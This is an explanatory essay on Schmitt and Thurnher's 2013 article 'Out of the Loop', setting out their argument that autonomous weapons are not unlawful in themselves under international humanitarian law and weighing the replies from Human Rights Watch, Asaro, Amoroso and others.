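# Schmitt and Thurnher's "Out of the Loop": the argument that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves

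## What is the article, and what was it answering?

*Out of the Loop* (2013), a law-journal article by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, argues that no rule of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, forbids autonomous weapons as a class. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that particular models might be illegal and that soldiers might use legal ones illegally, but they argue that existing rules already deal with both cases and that a treaty banning the weapons in advance would be a mistake.

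Schmitt and Thurnher both taught at the US Naval War College when they wrote "Out of the Loop". Schmitt chaired its International Law Department and held honorary professorships at the British universities of Exeter and Durham. Thurnher, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, was a military professor in the same department. They wrote in a personal capacity and state on the first page that their views are not official. But their account of what the United States was fielding and planning relies on Pentagon documents, including a set of undated talking points cited as "on file with author".

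### Six months of argument

The article came out of a quick exchange. On 19 November 2012 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch released *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, a 50-page report that it had written, as Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about 'killer robots'* records, together with the school's International Human Rights Clinic. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which set its own rules for such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy that any country had announced on the subject. Two days is too short a gap for the directive to have been a reply. (Schmitt and Thurnher date it to 2 November, which would put it before the report, but the document itself bears the date 21 November.)

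The Pentagon did not renounce autonomous weapons, but it required designs that would let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon meant to kill without a human choosing its targets needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, trace the whole public debate to the Pentagon's policy and the Human Rights Watch report, both from November 2012. They observe that the two organisations hardly engaged with each other's concerns in these documents. The Pentagon was writing rules for engineering work already under way, while Human Rights Watch was predicting where such work would lead in the long run. Anderson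 and Waxman were not neutral, having criticised the report themselves, but their observation helps to explain why the lawyers who answered Human Rights Watch spent so much effort on what future machines might be able to do.

Schmitt replied first, and alone, with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, published in February 2013 in the online features of the *Harvard National Security Journal*. He praised Human Rights Watch as one of the most sophisticated organisations in the field and wrote that they usually agreed, but he dismissed much of its report as wrong on the facts or the law. Thurnher had already written on the same subject. He published an article on "fully autonomous targeting" in a military journal in October 2012, a month before the report appeared, and a short legal note the following January.

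The joint article, 51 pages long, followed in the same journal in May 2013. A note on its first page acknowledges that it derives in part from Schmitt's reply, and it repeats whole passages. By then an organised movement was backing the proposed ban. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, began in April, and that in May the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria. So Schmitt and Thurnher were arguing against a demand that governments would soon have to answer.

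### What Human Rights Watch claimed

In their report, Human Rights Watch and the clinic judged that fully autonomous weapons "would appear to be incapable" of complying with the central rules of humanitarian law. Such machines, they argued, could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform, and could not exercise the human judgment needed to decide how much civilian harm an attack may lawfully cause. The machines would also lack compassion, which sometimes stops a soldier from killing even when no one is enforcing the law. A dictator could therefore order them to fire on the population without fearing that they would refuse.

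Human Rights Watch also argued that if a machine chose the target and killed civilians unlawfully, there would be no fair and effective way to decide which human should answer for it. In *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), it warned that this gap would weaken the law's power to deter later violations. It demanded that an international treaty and national laws ban the development, production and use of such weapons before anyone fielded them.

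Anderson and Waxman read Human Rights Watch's legal prediction as a claim about all future machines, however advanced artificial intelligence might become, and call it remarkable for that reason. Human Rights Watch was somewhat more careful, presenting the prediction as an initial evaluation and writing "would appear". The critics had still found a weakness, because an initial evaluation of current technology is not enough to support a permanent ban.

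### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Schmitt and Thurnher take their definition from the Pentagon's directive, which describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by a person. (Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) confirms that the department kept this definition when it reissued the directive in 2023.) The word "select" matters because a landmine goes off without an operator but does not choose among possible targets. Anderson and Waxman point out that the debate leaves such crude devices aside, and the Pentagon excluded mines from its directive.

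Human Rights Watch classified weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of choosing a target and attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon carries out the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher's example is the "fire and forget" missile, which locks on to a target the pilot has identified and guides itself there after launch. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and they were common long before 2012.

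A weapon with a human *on* the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls this a human-supervised autonomous weapon system. The article's examples are all defences against incoming fire. American forces had long used Aegis at sea and Patriot on land to defend against short-notice missile attacks, and Israel's Iron Dome had recently drawn attention by destroying rockets from Gaza.

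A weapon with the human *out* of the loop selects and attacks targets without supervision. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. The closest system they could name in American service was an air-launched decoy that flies a preprogrammed mission and jams enemy radar without using lethal force. They said a person would still have to program an autonomous weapon and decide to send it into a particular area. For the foreseeable future, they expected it to attack only targets that met preset criteria, within boundaries set by human operators. They knew of no country planning a weapon that would seek out and attack targets without such limits.

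Human Rights Watch wanted to ban only weapons with the human out of the loop, including any whose supervisor has so little control that the supervision is nominal. It left missile defences out of the ban. It regarded Iron Dome as "automatic" rather than autonomous, because the system follows a preprogrammed sequence in a structured environment. Schmitt and Thurnher class Iron Dome as autonomous but supervised, but they agree that the ban would not cover it.

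The article's labels can confuse a reader. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapon systems includes supervised systems such as Aegis and Patriot, so the statement that no such weapons exist can only refer to unsupervised ones. Schmitt and Thurnher also credit the Pentagon with the term "fully autonomous weapon system", which is not in its glossary. They hold that the only substantive difference between a supervised system and a fully autonomous one is careful monitoring by a human with the power to override. If that is right, the proposed ban depends on a small difference, and one that is hard to maintain, since an operator who can intervene when overseeing one launcher may be unable to when overseeing dozens at machine speed. Anderson and Waxman accordingly prefer to speak of a continuum, on which engineers automate one function after another. They also note that existing supervised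 systems mostly operate against other machines and in places such as the open sea, where few civilians are at risk. The record of these systems is therefore weak evidence about how an unsupervised weapon would perform on a crowded street.

### The rules that apply

Schmitt and Thurnher call international humanitarian law the law of armed conflict, its other common name. Its treaties bind the states that have joined them, while its customary rules bind all states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The most relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and codifies most of the rules on attacks. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher apply those rules to American weapons because they think most of them reflect customary law.

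Three of the rules come up repeatedly. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The duty to take feasible precautions requires attackers to do what is practicable to spare civilians, which can include choosing a different weapon.

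*Losing Humanity* invoked military necessity and the Martens Clause as well as distinction and proportionality. Schmitt and Thurnher treat military necessity as a principle underlying the whole body of law, not as a separate rule that a weapon could break. The Martens Clause is a treaty clause that protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch thought that fully autonomous weapons might contravene it.

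### An illegal weapon and an illegal use

The article's whole argument depends on a distinction Schmitt had already drawn in his reply, where he described weapons law as running along "two tracks". Some weapons are unlawful per se, meaning by their nature, whoever the target is. Biological weapons are the standard example, since an army that released a disease against enemy troops would break the law even though the troops are legitimate targets. A rifle is a lawful weapon, even though a soldier who shoots a civilian or a prisoner of war with it commits a crime. A weapon may be used only if it is lawful by nature and the particular use is also lawful. Lawyers who review a new weapon check whether it is unlawful by nature, using a few tests of whether it causes needless suffering, whether it can be aimed, and whether its effects can be controlled. Whether a given attack is lawful depends on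 the circumstances.

Schmitt and Thurnher accuse Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of a weapon. Suppose that a robot cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. Sending it into a market town would be illegal, but on their account there might still be other places where commanders could lawfully send it. To show that the weapon itself is unlawful, a critic has to establish that it could not lawfully be used anywhere.

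The charge has some force against the report's wording, which moves from rules about how armies must conduct attacks to a verdict on a kind of machine. But Schmitt writes in his reply that if the weapons really could not meet the legal standards Human Rights Watch cited, customary law would already make them unlawful as such, without a treaty. *Losing Humanity* can be read as claiming that the machines would fail those standards wherever armies were likely to send them. On this reading, Human Rights Watch was making a prediction about technology and military habits, which might be right or wrong, rather than confusing two kinds of law. The distinction between rules on attacks and rules on weapons also doesn't settle what states should do next, since they can ban by treaty a weapon that existing law permits.

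### The four conclusions

Schmitt and Thurnher finish with four conclusions:

1. Autonomous weapon systems are not unlawful per se. An individual model might be, but autonomy alone does not make a weapon cause needless suffering, prevent anyone from aiming it, or put its effects beyond control.
2. Using them is lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, as with every lawful weapon "from rocks to rockets". The authors consider the existing restrictions on use strong enough to protect civilians.
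3. Humans are never really out of the loop. People decide when and where to deploy the weapon and what limits to program into it, so the judgments that the law requires remain human ones, even if people sometimes make them earlier than they used to.
4. Humans are always accountable. A person programs the weapon and a person orders it into battle, and the ordinary law of war crimes applies to both.

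Schmitt also makes the claims about the weapon and its use in the conclusion to his February reply, but not the claim about the loop. That claim explains the quotation marks in the joint article's title, because Schmitt and Thurnher think "out of the loop" is a somewhat misleading name for these weapons. They say the claim holds "absent dramatic improvements in artificial intelligence", but they put no such condition on accountability, where they write "always".

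## Are autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves?

Under Additional Protocol I, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes needless suffering, cannot be aimed at a military target, or has effects that cannot be controlled. A treaty can also ban a particular weapon by name, but none banned autonomous weapons when Schmitt and Thurnher wrote.

### Unnecessary suffering

Article 35(2) forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The rule dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and protects combatants, since other rules protect civilians. A weapon may wound and kill, but it may not cause suffering that serves no military purpose.

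Schmitt and Thurnher argue that autonomy has no bearing on this test, which concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits. A bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer chose the target. The combination of an autonomous aircraft and a bomb whose fragments were designed to be hard for surgeons to find would be unlawful per se, but the same bomb would be just as illegal on a piloted aircraft. Human Rights Watch did not base its case on this rule, and its dispute with Schmitt and Thurnher is about aiming.

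### Weapons that cannot be aimed

Article 51(4)(b) counts an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". The standard has risen with technology. Schmitt and Thurnher note that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today.

Schmitt and Thurnher's main precedent is the Scud, a missile that Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq's attacks on cities were illegal because the missile was too inaccurate to reliably hit any of the military targets there. The missile itself was lawful because Iraq could also fire it at troops in open desert, and it did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians.

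Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even an autonomous weapon "completely incapable" of telling soldiers from civilians would not be unlawful in itself, because commanders could lawfully use it where there are no civilians. They could send it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or use it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. They could not lawfully use it along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic.

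The analogy with the Scud is imperfect. A Scud's crew picks the target, so although the missile may miss, a commander can mark out an area around the aiming point and consider who lives there. An autonomous weapon searches for its targets, so there is no such area unless somebody defines one. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore require that a weapon that cannot distinguish be capable of geographical restriction, either through short range and endurance or through boundaries programmed by an operator. They add that it must "arguably" also be capable of a time limit, since few areas are always free of civilians. The "arguably" is hard to justify, because a patch of desert that is empty at launch may have herders on it two days later, and a geographical limit would not protect them.

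Schmitt and Thurnher argue that an autonomous weapon designed to kill people in cities must have sensors and software good enough to tell civilians from fighters, because the two regularly mix there. They consider a weapon without that ability unlawful per se, even if nobody has yet fired it.

Schmitt and Thurnher also thought that Human Rights Watch underestimated the technology. Sensors could already measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its means of propulsion and intercept its communications. They also argued that autonomous weapons must not be held to a higher legal standard than human-operated ones. Fighters have posed as civilians for centuries, and nobody has concluded that the weapons they evaded were indiscriminate. Pilots routinely fire at aircraft too far away to see. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they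 believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

That disaster is good evidence that people misread accurate data, but weaker evidence that a machine would have done better, because what the computers got right was a measurement. Human Rights Watch's reply, *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), accepted that sensing and processing would improve, but argued that recognising a fighter in civilian clothes, or a soldier trying to surrender, also requires reading intentions from tone of voice, expression and posture. Even if that is right, it is an argument against sending a machine to look for people in a crowd, and has little to do with finding a tank.

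### Effects that nobody can limit

Article 51(4)(c) prohibits weapons whose harm cannot be contained, even if they hit their intended targets. This includes biological weapons, because disease spreads, so a state could not lawfully put one on an autonomous platform. Schmitt and Thurnher add the example of an autonomous cyber weapon that seeks out and attacks infrastructure shared by soldiers and civilians. It would be unlawful per se if its malware were likely to spread into the civilian network and cause injury or physical damage.

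Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that autonomy "need not" produce uncontrollable effects. The disease example supports them, since the payload alone causes the problem. The malware example supports them less clearly, since software that finds its own targets and moves between networks may spread partly because it is autonomous. A physical weapon that roamed without limits would raise a similar worry. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article that defends much the same thesis, concedes that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and area could present grave risks to large areas. Autonomy can therefore contribute to uncontrollable effects. Most models avoid such effects because their designers or users limit where and how long they operate, so these limits matter a good deal more than their brief treatment in "Out of the Loop" suggests.

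### Possible uses and intended uses

Schmitt and Thurnher state the aiming test in two ways. Arguing against Human Rights Watch, they write that a weapon is unlawful only if there are "no circumstances" in which an army could use it without excessive risk to civilians. Three pages later they add the words "given its intended use", which changes the result for a street-fighting robot that cannot recognise civilians. The robot would pass the first version, since an army could always use it in a desert. Schmitt and Thurnher say that it is unlawful per se, so they must be relying on the second version. They confirm this when they discuss weapons reviews, where intended use is the "sole context" that counts.

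The Scud and desert examples therefore prove less than they seem to, because a possible lawful use makes a weapon lawful only if its owner intends to use it that way. If armies want some models for wars among civilians, and those models cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, they are unlawful on Schmitt and Thurnher's own test. Human Rights Watch's prediction about technology and military habits is therefore relevant to the legality of the weapon itself, as well as to how soldiers use it. But the prediction does not show that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, because armies want some of them for places without civilians, and one lawful model is enough to refute a claim about all of them.

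It is less clear whose intention matters. A defence ministry could label a weapon "for desert use" and send it to a city the following year. A legal commentary that Schmitt and Thurnher quote in a footnote refers instead to a weapon's "normal or expected use". That wording is better because it would let a lawyer consider what armies are likely to do as well as what they write in the manual.

Human Rights Watch supported the point about likely behaviour by comparing autonomous weapons to cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Before states adopted a treaty against cluster munitions in 2008, defenders of these weapons often argued that armies could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an unpopulated desert. In practice, armies used them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch concluded that one can nearly always imagine a lawful use for a bad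 weapon, and that this should not legitimise it.

The comparison with cluster munitions is a serious warning from history, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves. States dealt with cluster munitions by writing a new treaty, which suggests that many of them did not think the general rules had settled the matter. Human Rights Watch itself used the comparison to argue for new law.

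In Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, gives a real rather than hypothetical example of a lawful use. The Israeli Harpy detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them. Whoever launches it does not know which radars it will hit, but knows that it will attack only radars, within a certain area and for a limited time. Crootof argues that this lets a commander judge the risk to civilians in advance, and warns against sending autonomous weapons on long unsupervised missions or into unfamiliar territory. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the vast majority of autonomous weapons now in use or development target equipment such as tanks, ships and missiles. Some of these can still hit civilian objects by mistake. An anti-tank weapon might attack a bulldozer, for example, so an army should keep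 it away from building sites. The cluster-munitions comparison is most worrying for weapons that target people, since an army that owns one will be tempted to use it where people are.

### Soldiers who have stopped fighting

Schmitt and Thurnher's desert example deals only with civilians, but a desert without civilians may still contain other people whom the law protects. Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, accepts that distinction and proportionality pose no obstacle where there are no civilians. But attackers must also spare enemies who are *hors de combat*, meaning those who have surrendered, been captured, or been wounded too badly to defend themselves. This rule applies on practically every battlefield. A machine that destroys a tank in the desert may next have to recognise that the crew climbing out with their hands up are surrendering.

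Amoroso raises the obvious reply that bomber crews at high altitude cannot see who is surrendering either, yet nobody calls their aircraft unlawful per se. He answers that a court can punish a human who attacks the helpless, while punishing anyone is much harder when a machine does it. This answer shifts the objection from the weapon's nature to accountability and does not refute the comparison with bombers.

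The protocol's wording also supports the defenders. A soldier must "clearly" express an intention to surrender, and an attacker must spare those who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* infers that the duty depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear the wounded, so the law requires more of him than of a pilot overhead. Some existing systems can already recognise raised hands. Yet the same article says that combat systems must be able to recognise and respond to surrender, which is more than Schmitt and Thurnher asked of their desert weapon. A ground robot with cameras a few metres from its targets should be compared to the infantryman, and one that could not recognise surrender or injury would fall short of that standard even where there were no civilians.

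### What a weapons review examines

States are supposed to identify unlawful weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies a weapon and continues through development. It also covers new methods of warfare, such as using a swarm of autonomous weapons to besiege a town by attacking every vehicle that enters or leaves.

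The United States and other non-parties have a lighter duty. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that customary law requires them to review a weapon before they use it, though they acknowledge that some commentators see disagreement about this. They find no consensus that customary law requires a review of new methods of warfare. For autonomous weapons, American policy goes further and requires a legal review at both stages of Pentagon approval.

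The reviewers' questions are narrow. Schmitt and Thurnher take the US Air Force's instruction as their model. Its lawyers ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it would cause superfluous injury, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military objective. They do not normally consider proportionality or feasible precautions, because both depend on the particular attack. (Schmitt and Thurnher make an exception for a weapon with a single predictable use, such as malware written for one operation.)

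Schmitt and Thurnher do not offer legal reviews of weapons as the main protection for civilians. They doubt that reviews will impede the development of autonomous weapons as a class, and they consider the rules on use more relevant. Human Rights Watch also noted that some countries do not review new or modified weapons at all. It argued that a treaty ban would make it clear even to those countries that autonomous weapons are unlawful.

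Weapons that change after approval are harder to review. Schmitt and Thurnher say that any significant modification requires a new review, and the Air Force instruction also covers planned modifications. A software update fits this rule because someone decides to release it and can have it reviewed first. Schmitt and Thurnher also predict that autonomous systems will "adapt and learn" from their surroundings, but their discussion of reviews does not address whether learning counts as modification. If a weapon alters its own targeting behaviour in the field, there may be no point at which anyone would think to review it, and the version that attacks may differ from the one that passed.

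Amoroso argues that learning, combined with a changing battlefield, may make it virtually impossible to foresee every action the machine takes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that a weapon need only be predictable enough for its mission, and that less predictable weapons will have fewer lawful missions. This is sensible, but a commander can apply it only if someone has measured how much the weapon may change from the version engineers tested. Schmitt and Thurnher expected lawyers to work closely with engineers on measures of reliability, and compared the task to reviewing any other complicated modern weapon. The comparison is fair for a weapon that stops learning before deployment, but one that keeps learning would need either repeated reviews or firm limits on what it may change.

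### The Martens Clause

All three tests concern a weapon's effects, but some critics object to a machine making the decision to kill. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people have a duty not to delegate that decision, and that a human must determine "in each and every case" whether lethal force is legitimate. If Asaro is right, an autonomous weapon that kills is wrong even in the empty desert. The most likely basis for this objection in existing law is the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience.

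The International Committee of the Red Cross (2017) traces the Martens Clause from the preamble of an 1899 Hague Convention to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. In Additional Protocol I, the clause begins "In cases not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements". Schmitt and Thurnher read those words as making the clause a failsafe that applies only where treaty law has a gap. They see little gap left, because treaties on incendiary weapons, air-delivered mines and cluster munitions restrict what an autonomous weapon may carry, and general rules govern the rest. They consider it very unlikely that a future weapon could comply with all of that law and still be illegal under the clause.

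Human Rights Watch replied that the treaties on particular munitions regulate only the payload and that the general rules are too general to "cover" autonomous weapons. It concluded that the Martens Clause therefore applies and makes humanity and public conscience independent legal standards. On this view, a weapon that conflicts with either standard is "arguably unlawful". Human Rights Watch added that, even if the standards are not independent, lawyers should at least use them to interpret existing rules where there is doubt.

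Both sides cite the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 called the Martens clause an effective means of addressing "the rapid evolution of military technology". Amoroso points out that the court rejected Russia's argument that the clause no longer applied because later treaties had codified the law of war. He thinks Schmitt's position resembles Russia's, but the resemblance is only partial, since Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the clause still applies where there is a gap in the law. The two sides disagree about what counts as a gap. Schmitt and Thurnher are more convincing on this for most weapons, because the rules on distinction apply to a new missile without naming it. They are less convincing on Asaro's objection, because no rule they cite specifies who or what must make the decision to kill.

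Even if there is a gap in the law, anyone relying on the Martens Clause has to show what public conscience demands. Human Rights Watch relied on a 2013 online survey of 1,000 Americans, weighted to represent the country. Among those with a view, 68 per cent opposed the move toward fully autonomous weapons, 48 per cent strongly, and 32 per cent favoured it. Active-duty military personnel were among the firmest opponents, at 73 per cent. Because the figures exclude people who were unsure and come from one country at an early stage of the debate, they are better evidence of unease than of a settled moral judgment, let alone one that binds every state. In "Jus nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause", a chapter of *Robot Law*, Asaro treats public conscience as more than public opinion. Conscience involves a sense of duty, although surveys can help to show its general direction.

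Tyler Evans, in a note for the *Hofstra Law Review*, calls the Martens Clause a "tenuous but discernible threat" to autonomous weapons. Evans argues that a broad reading of public conscience could prohibit the weapons before they exist, whereas distinction and proportionality can be applied only after examining a weapon's use and effects. Amoroso wants a ban but denies that the clause can outlaw the weapons by itself. In Amoroso's view, states never meant to make humanity and public conscience independent sources of law, but governments and campaigners can invoke them when they press for a new treaty.

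The ban on blinding lasers, the precedent Human Rights Watch chose, fits Amoroso's account. At expert meetings from 1989 to 1991, many participants thought that blinding people with lasers would offend humanity and public conscience, but there was no consensus that the core rules already made such weapons unlawful. States banned them in 1995 by negotiating a protocol.

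## Can a weapon that cannot make legal judgments be used lawfully?

An army can use a lawful weapon illegally, and most of the rules on use require judgment. Attackers must decide whether the civilian harm they expect is excessive, whether a safer method is practicable, and whether they are sure enough of a target to fire. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that autonomous weapons are unlikely to be able to make these judgments "for the foreseeable future". They argue that the weapons can still comply with the law because people can make the judgments in advance, and they call some lawyers' inference to the contrary unfounded.

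### One civilian per tank

Proportionality is the hardest case. American forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian harm that accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the chance that people are inside nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that a computer could run a similar estimate, but the harm must then be weighed against military advantage, which depends on how the war is going. A strike that destroys a command post and kills five civilians gains more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank that is firing on friendly troops matters more than one far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that anyone will soon program a machine to assess military advantage reliably.

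Their solution is for a person to weigh the military gain against the civilian harm in advance and set a numerical limit for the weapon to apply. Suppose a commander in a high-intensity war judges that destroying an enemy tank would justify the expected loss of one civilian life, a value that Schmitt and Thurnher consider generally reasonable. An operator sets the limit at one. When the weapon finds a tank, it estimates how many civilians an attack would kill and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is 0.2, it may attack. If the tank is beside a crowded bus and the estimate is six, it holds fire.

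How conservative the limit on civilian harm must be depends on who can change it and when. If developers fix it permanently, it has to be very conservative, and when the fighting dies down and a tank no longer justifies any civilian deaths, the commander must not use the weapon. If the limit is adjustable, operators could lower it to zero before launch or change it remotely while the weapon is searching. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect later systems to adjust the limit themselves, using variables that people specified beforehand. The limit might rise, for example, when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks or a tank heading towards the front.

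The example does not address the total number of expected deaths. With a limit of one per tank, the total could reach thirty if the weapon found thirty tanks, and destroying the thirtieth tank may be worth much less than destroying the first. Schmitt and Thurnher do require commanders to ask whether the attacks that follow a launch are likely to cause excessive harm. To answer, commanders must predict how many tanks the weapon will find and who will be near them, which is harder than putting a value on one tank.

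Schmitt and Thurnher regard the order to launch as the decisive moment. The commander has to understand the weapon's range and blast radius, and the values that someone else may have programmed into it. A court would ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the commander knew. An attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen has not broken the proportionality rule if five would not have been excessive.

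### When circumstances change after launch

A pilot can sometimes call off an attack at the last moment, but the last human judgment about an autonomous weapon may be hours or days old. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the risk of unexpected results grows the longer it has been since a human last programmed the weapon, so the decision to use it generally becomes less reasonable. Their example is a limit based on people's daily movements in an area, which can change after the limit is set.

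Suppose an operator launches the tank-hunting weapon on Monday, and by Wednesday refugees have filled the road and the enemy army has begun to collapse. Good sensors might detect the refugees and raise the estimate of civilian harm, but they would not detect that destroying a tank no longer justifies killing a civilian. Someone would have to lower the weapon's limit on civilian harm, and Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that this may be impossible under water or where the enemy is jamming communications. They also expect armies to want autonomous weapons partly because of jamming, so remote adjustment will often be unavailable where the weapons are most useful.

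Human Rights Watch replied in 2014 that deciding to deploy an autonomous weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. It argued that a commander who deploys one relies on predictions by programmers and manufacturers, who cannot anticipate every situation it will face. No human is exercising judgment when the weapon fires, and the machine is incapable of human judgment.

Crootof responds in her Völkerrechtsblog post that critics are treating the weapon as if it were a commander. The legal test is whether a reasonable human commander would have authorised its use. She would allow this if the commander first determined that every action the weapon might take, within a set area and time, would be proportionate. Her test is stricter than that of Schmitt and Thurnher, who ask only whether excessive harm is likely.

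Human Rights Watch is right that the two decisions differ, but the proportionality rule concerns what an attacker expects, and people can form expectations in advance. A better legal basis for its objection is the duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive. Preset limits can cancel an attack in response to changes that programmers foresaw and sensors can detect. For other changes, there may be nobody watching who could notice them. The argument that people can make the judgment earlier therefore works well for a radar-hunting weapon on a short flight, but badly for one that roams for weeks. Schmitt and Thurnher set no maximum time, though they mention an American anti-submarine vessel designed to stay at sea for up to 90 days. Its designers required human approval for attacks, at least at first, and a mission of that length seems to need it.

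### How sure the weapon must be

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher read this as barring an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances, so the attacker need not be certain. A weapon could approximate this standard by assigning values to what its sensors detect. A small body, which suggests a child, would lower the probability that the target is a combatant, while a rifle or a missile launch would raise it. The weapon would not fire if the probability were below a preset threshold.

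Schmitt and Thurnher add that the threshold has to suit the place, because the law tolerates more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. Even with the same sensors and software, a threshold that works in one place may fail in another. Suppose that a weapon classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians correctly. Among 1,000 people of whom half are fighters, it would mark 500 as targets, and 25 of those would be civilians. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are fighters, it would mark 140, and 45 of those, nearly a third, would be civilians. An operator who misjudges how many civilians are present will therefore misjudge how far to trust the weapon.

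A frightened soldier may shoot first, but a commander can program a machine to wait until someone fires at it, and accept the risk of losing it. That would remove much of the doubt about who is fighting.

### Choosing the least harmful weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher put most weight on the duty to take feasible precautions, which they call the key to the controversy. The law forbids using an autonomous weapon that is likely to harm more civilians than an available human-controlled weapon, if the human-controlled weapon is as likely to succeed and poses no significant risk to its operator. Attackers also have to verify their targets, so they would have to send a reconnaissance drone ahead if it could locate the enemy more precisely without undue risk to the drone or to other operations.

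Armies want autonomous weapons because they keep soldiers out of danger and keep working when radio links fail. Against a well-armed enemy, a piloted aircraft endangers its crew and jamming may disable a remotely piloted one, so the rule's qualifications may leave an autonomous weapon as the only feasible choice. The rule constrains armies more when they fight a weak enemy, because a remotely piloted drone can then often do the same job. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity".

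Human Rights Watch objected that the argument assumes armies will obey the law. Some armies have little respect for it, and others that usually comply might be tempted to ignore the rule in dire circumstances. This is a good reason to doubt how much protection civilians would get in practice, but it does not rule out lawful use by an army willing to follow the rule.

### Asaro's rival account

Asaro's "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" makes a rival argument but doesn't respond to Schmitt and Thurnher, since it appeared in 2012, the year before "Out of the Loop". Asaro was replying to Anderson and Waxman and to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from doing anything the law prohibits.

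Asaro argues that states wrote the law of war for human beings and that it presupposes human judgment. Civilians, for example, lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A man with a rifle on a village road may be an insurgent, or he may be guarding his family. Telling which requires understanding his situation and motives, and Asaro doubts that a program could do that.

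Asaro's main argument is that a machine ought not to decide on life and death, however well it performs, so the argument does not depend on his doubt that a machine could perform acceptably. He reasons that military authority passes from one responsible human to another, and a machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can delegate the decision to it. If engineers built a system that recognised civilians better than soldiers do, he would have it advise the soldiers.

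Schmitt and Thurnher could reply that their commander delegates only measurement. Their main disagreement with Asaro is over whether a human must judge each use of force separately or may judge a class of attacks beforehand. The treaty rules Schmitt and Thurnher quote do not settle this in Asaro's favour. States assumed that combatants would be human because there were no others, and that assumption is weak evidence of a rule against anything else. Asaro's principle is more persuasive as a proposal for new law, and he wants states to write it into a treaty.

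### Human soldiers as the standard

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that machines should not be held to a higher standard than humans for these judgments either, since the law requires only reasonableness. They cite two mistaken shootdowns by American forces. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Pentagon investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, having mistaken them for Iraqi aircraft even after flying close enough to look at them. Errors aboard the radar plane monitoring the area contributed.

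Two disasters are too few to show how often a machine would have done better. How often it would matters because the precautions rule may require an army to choose the system that makes fewer mistakes.

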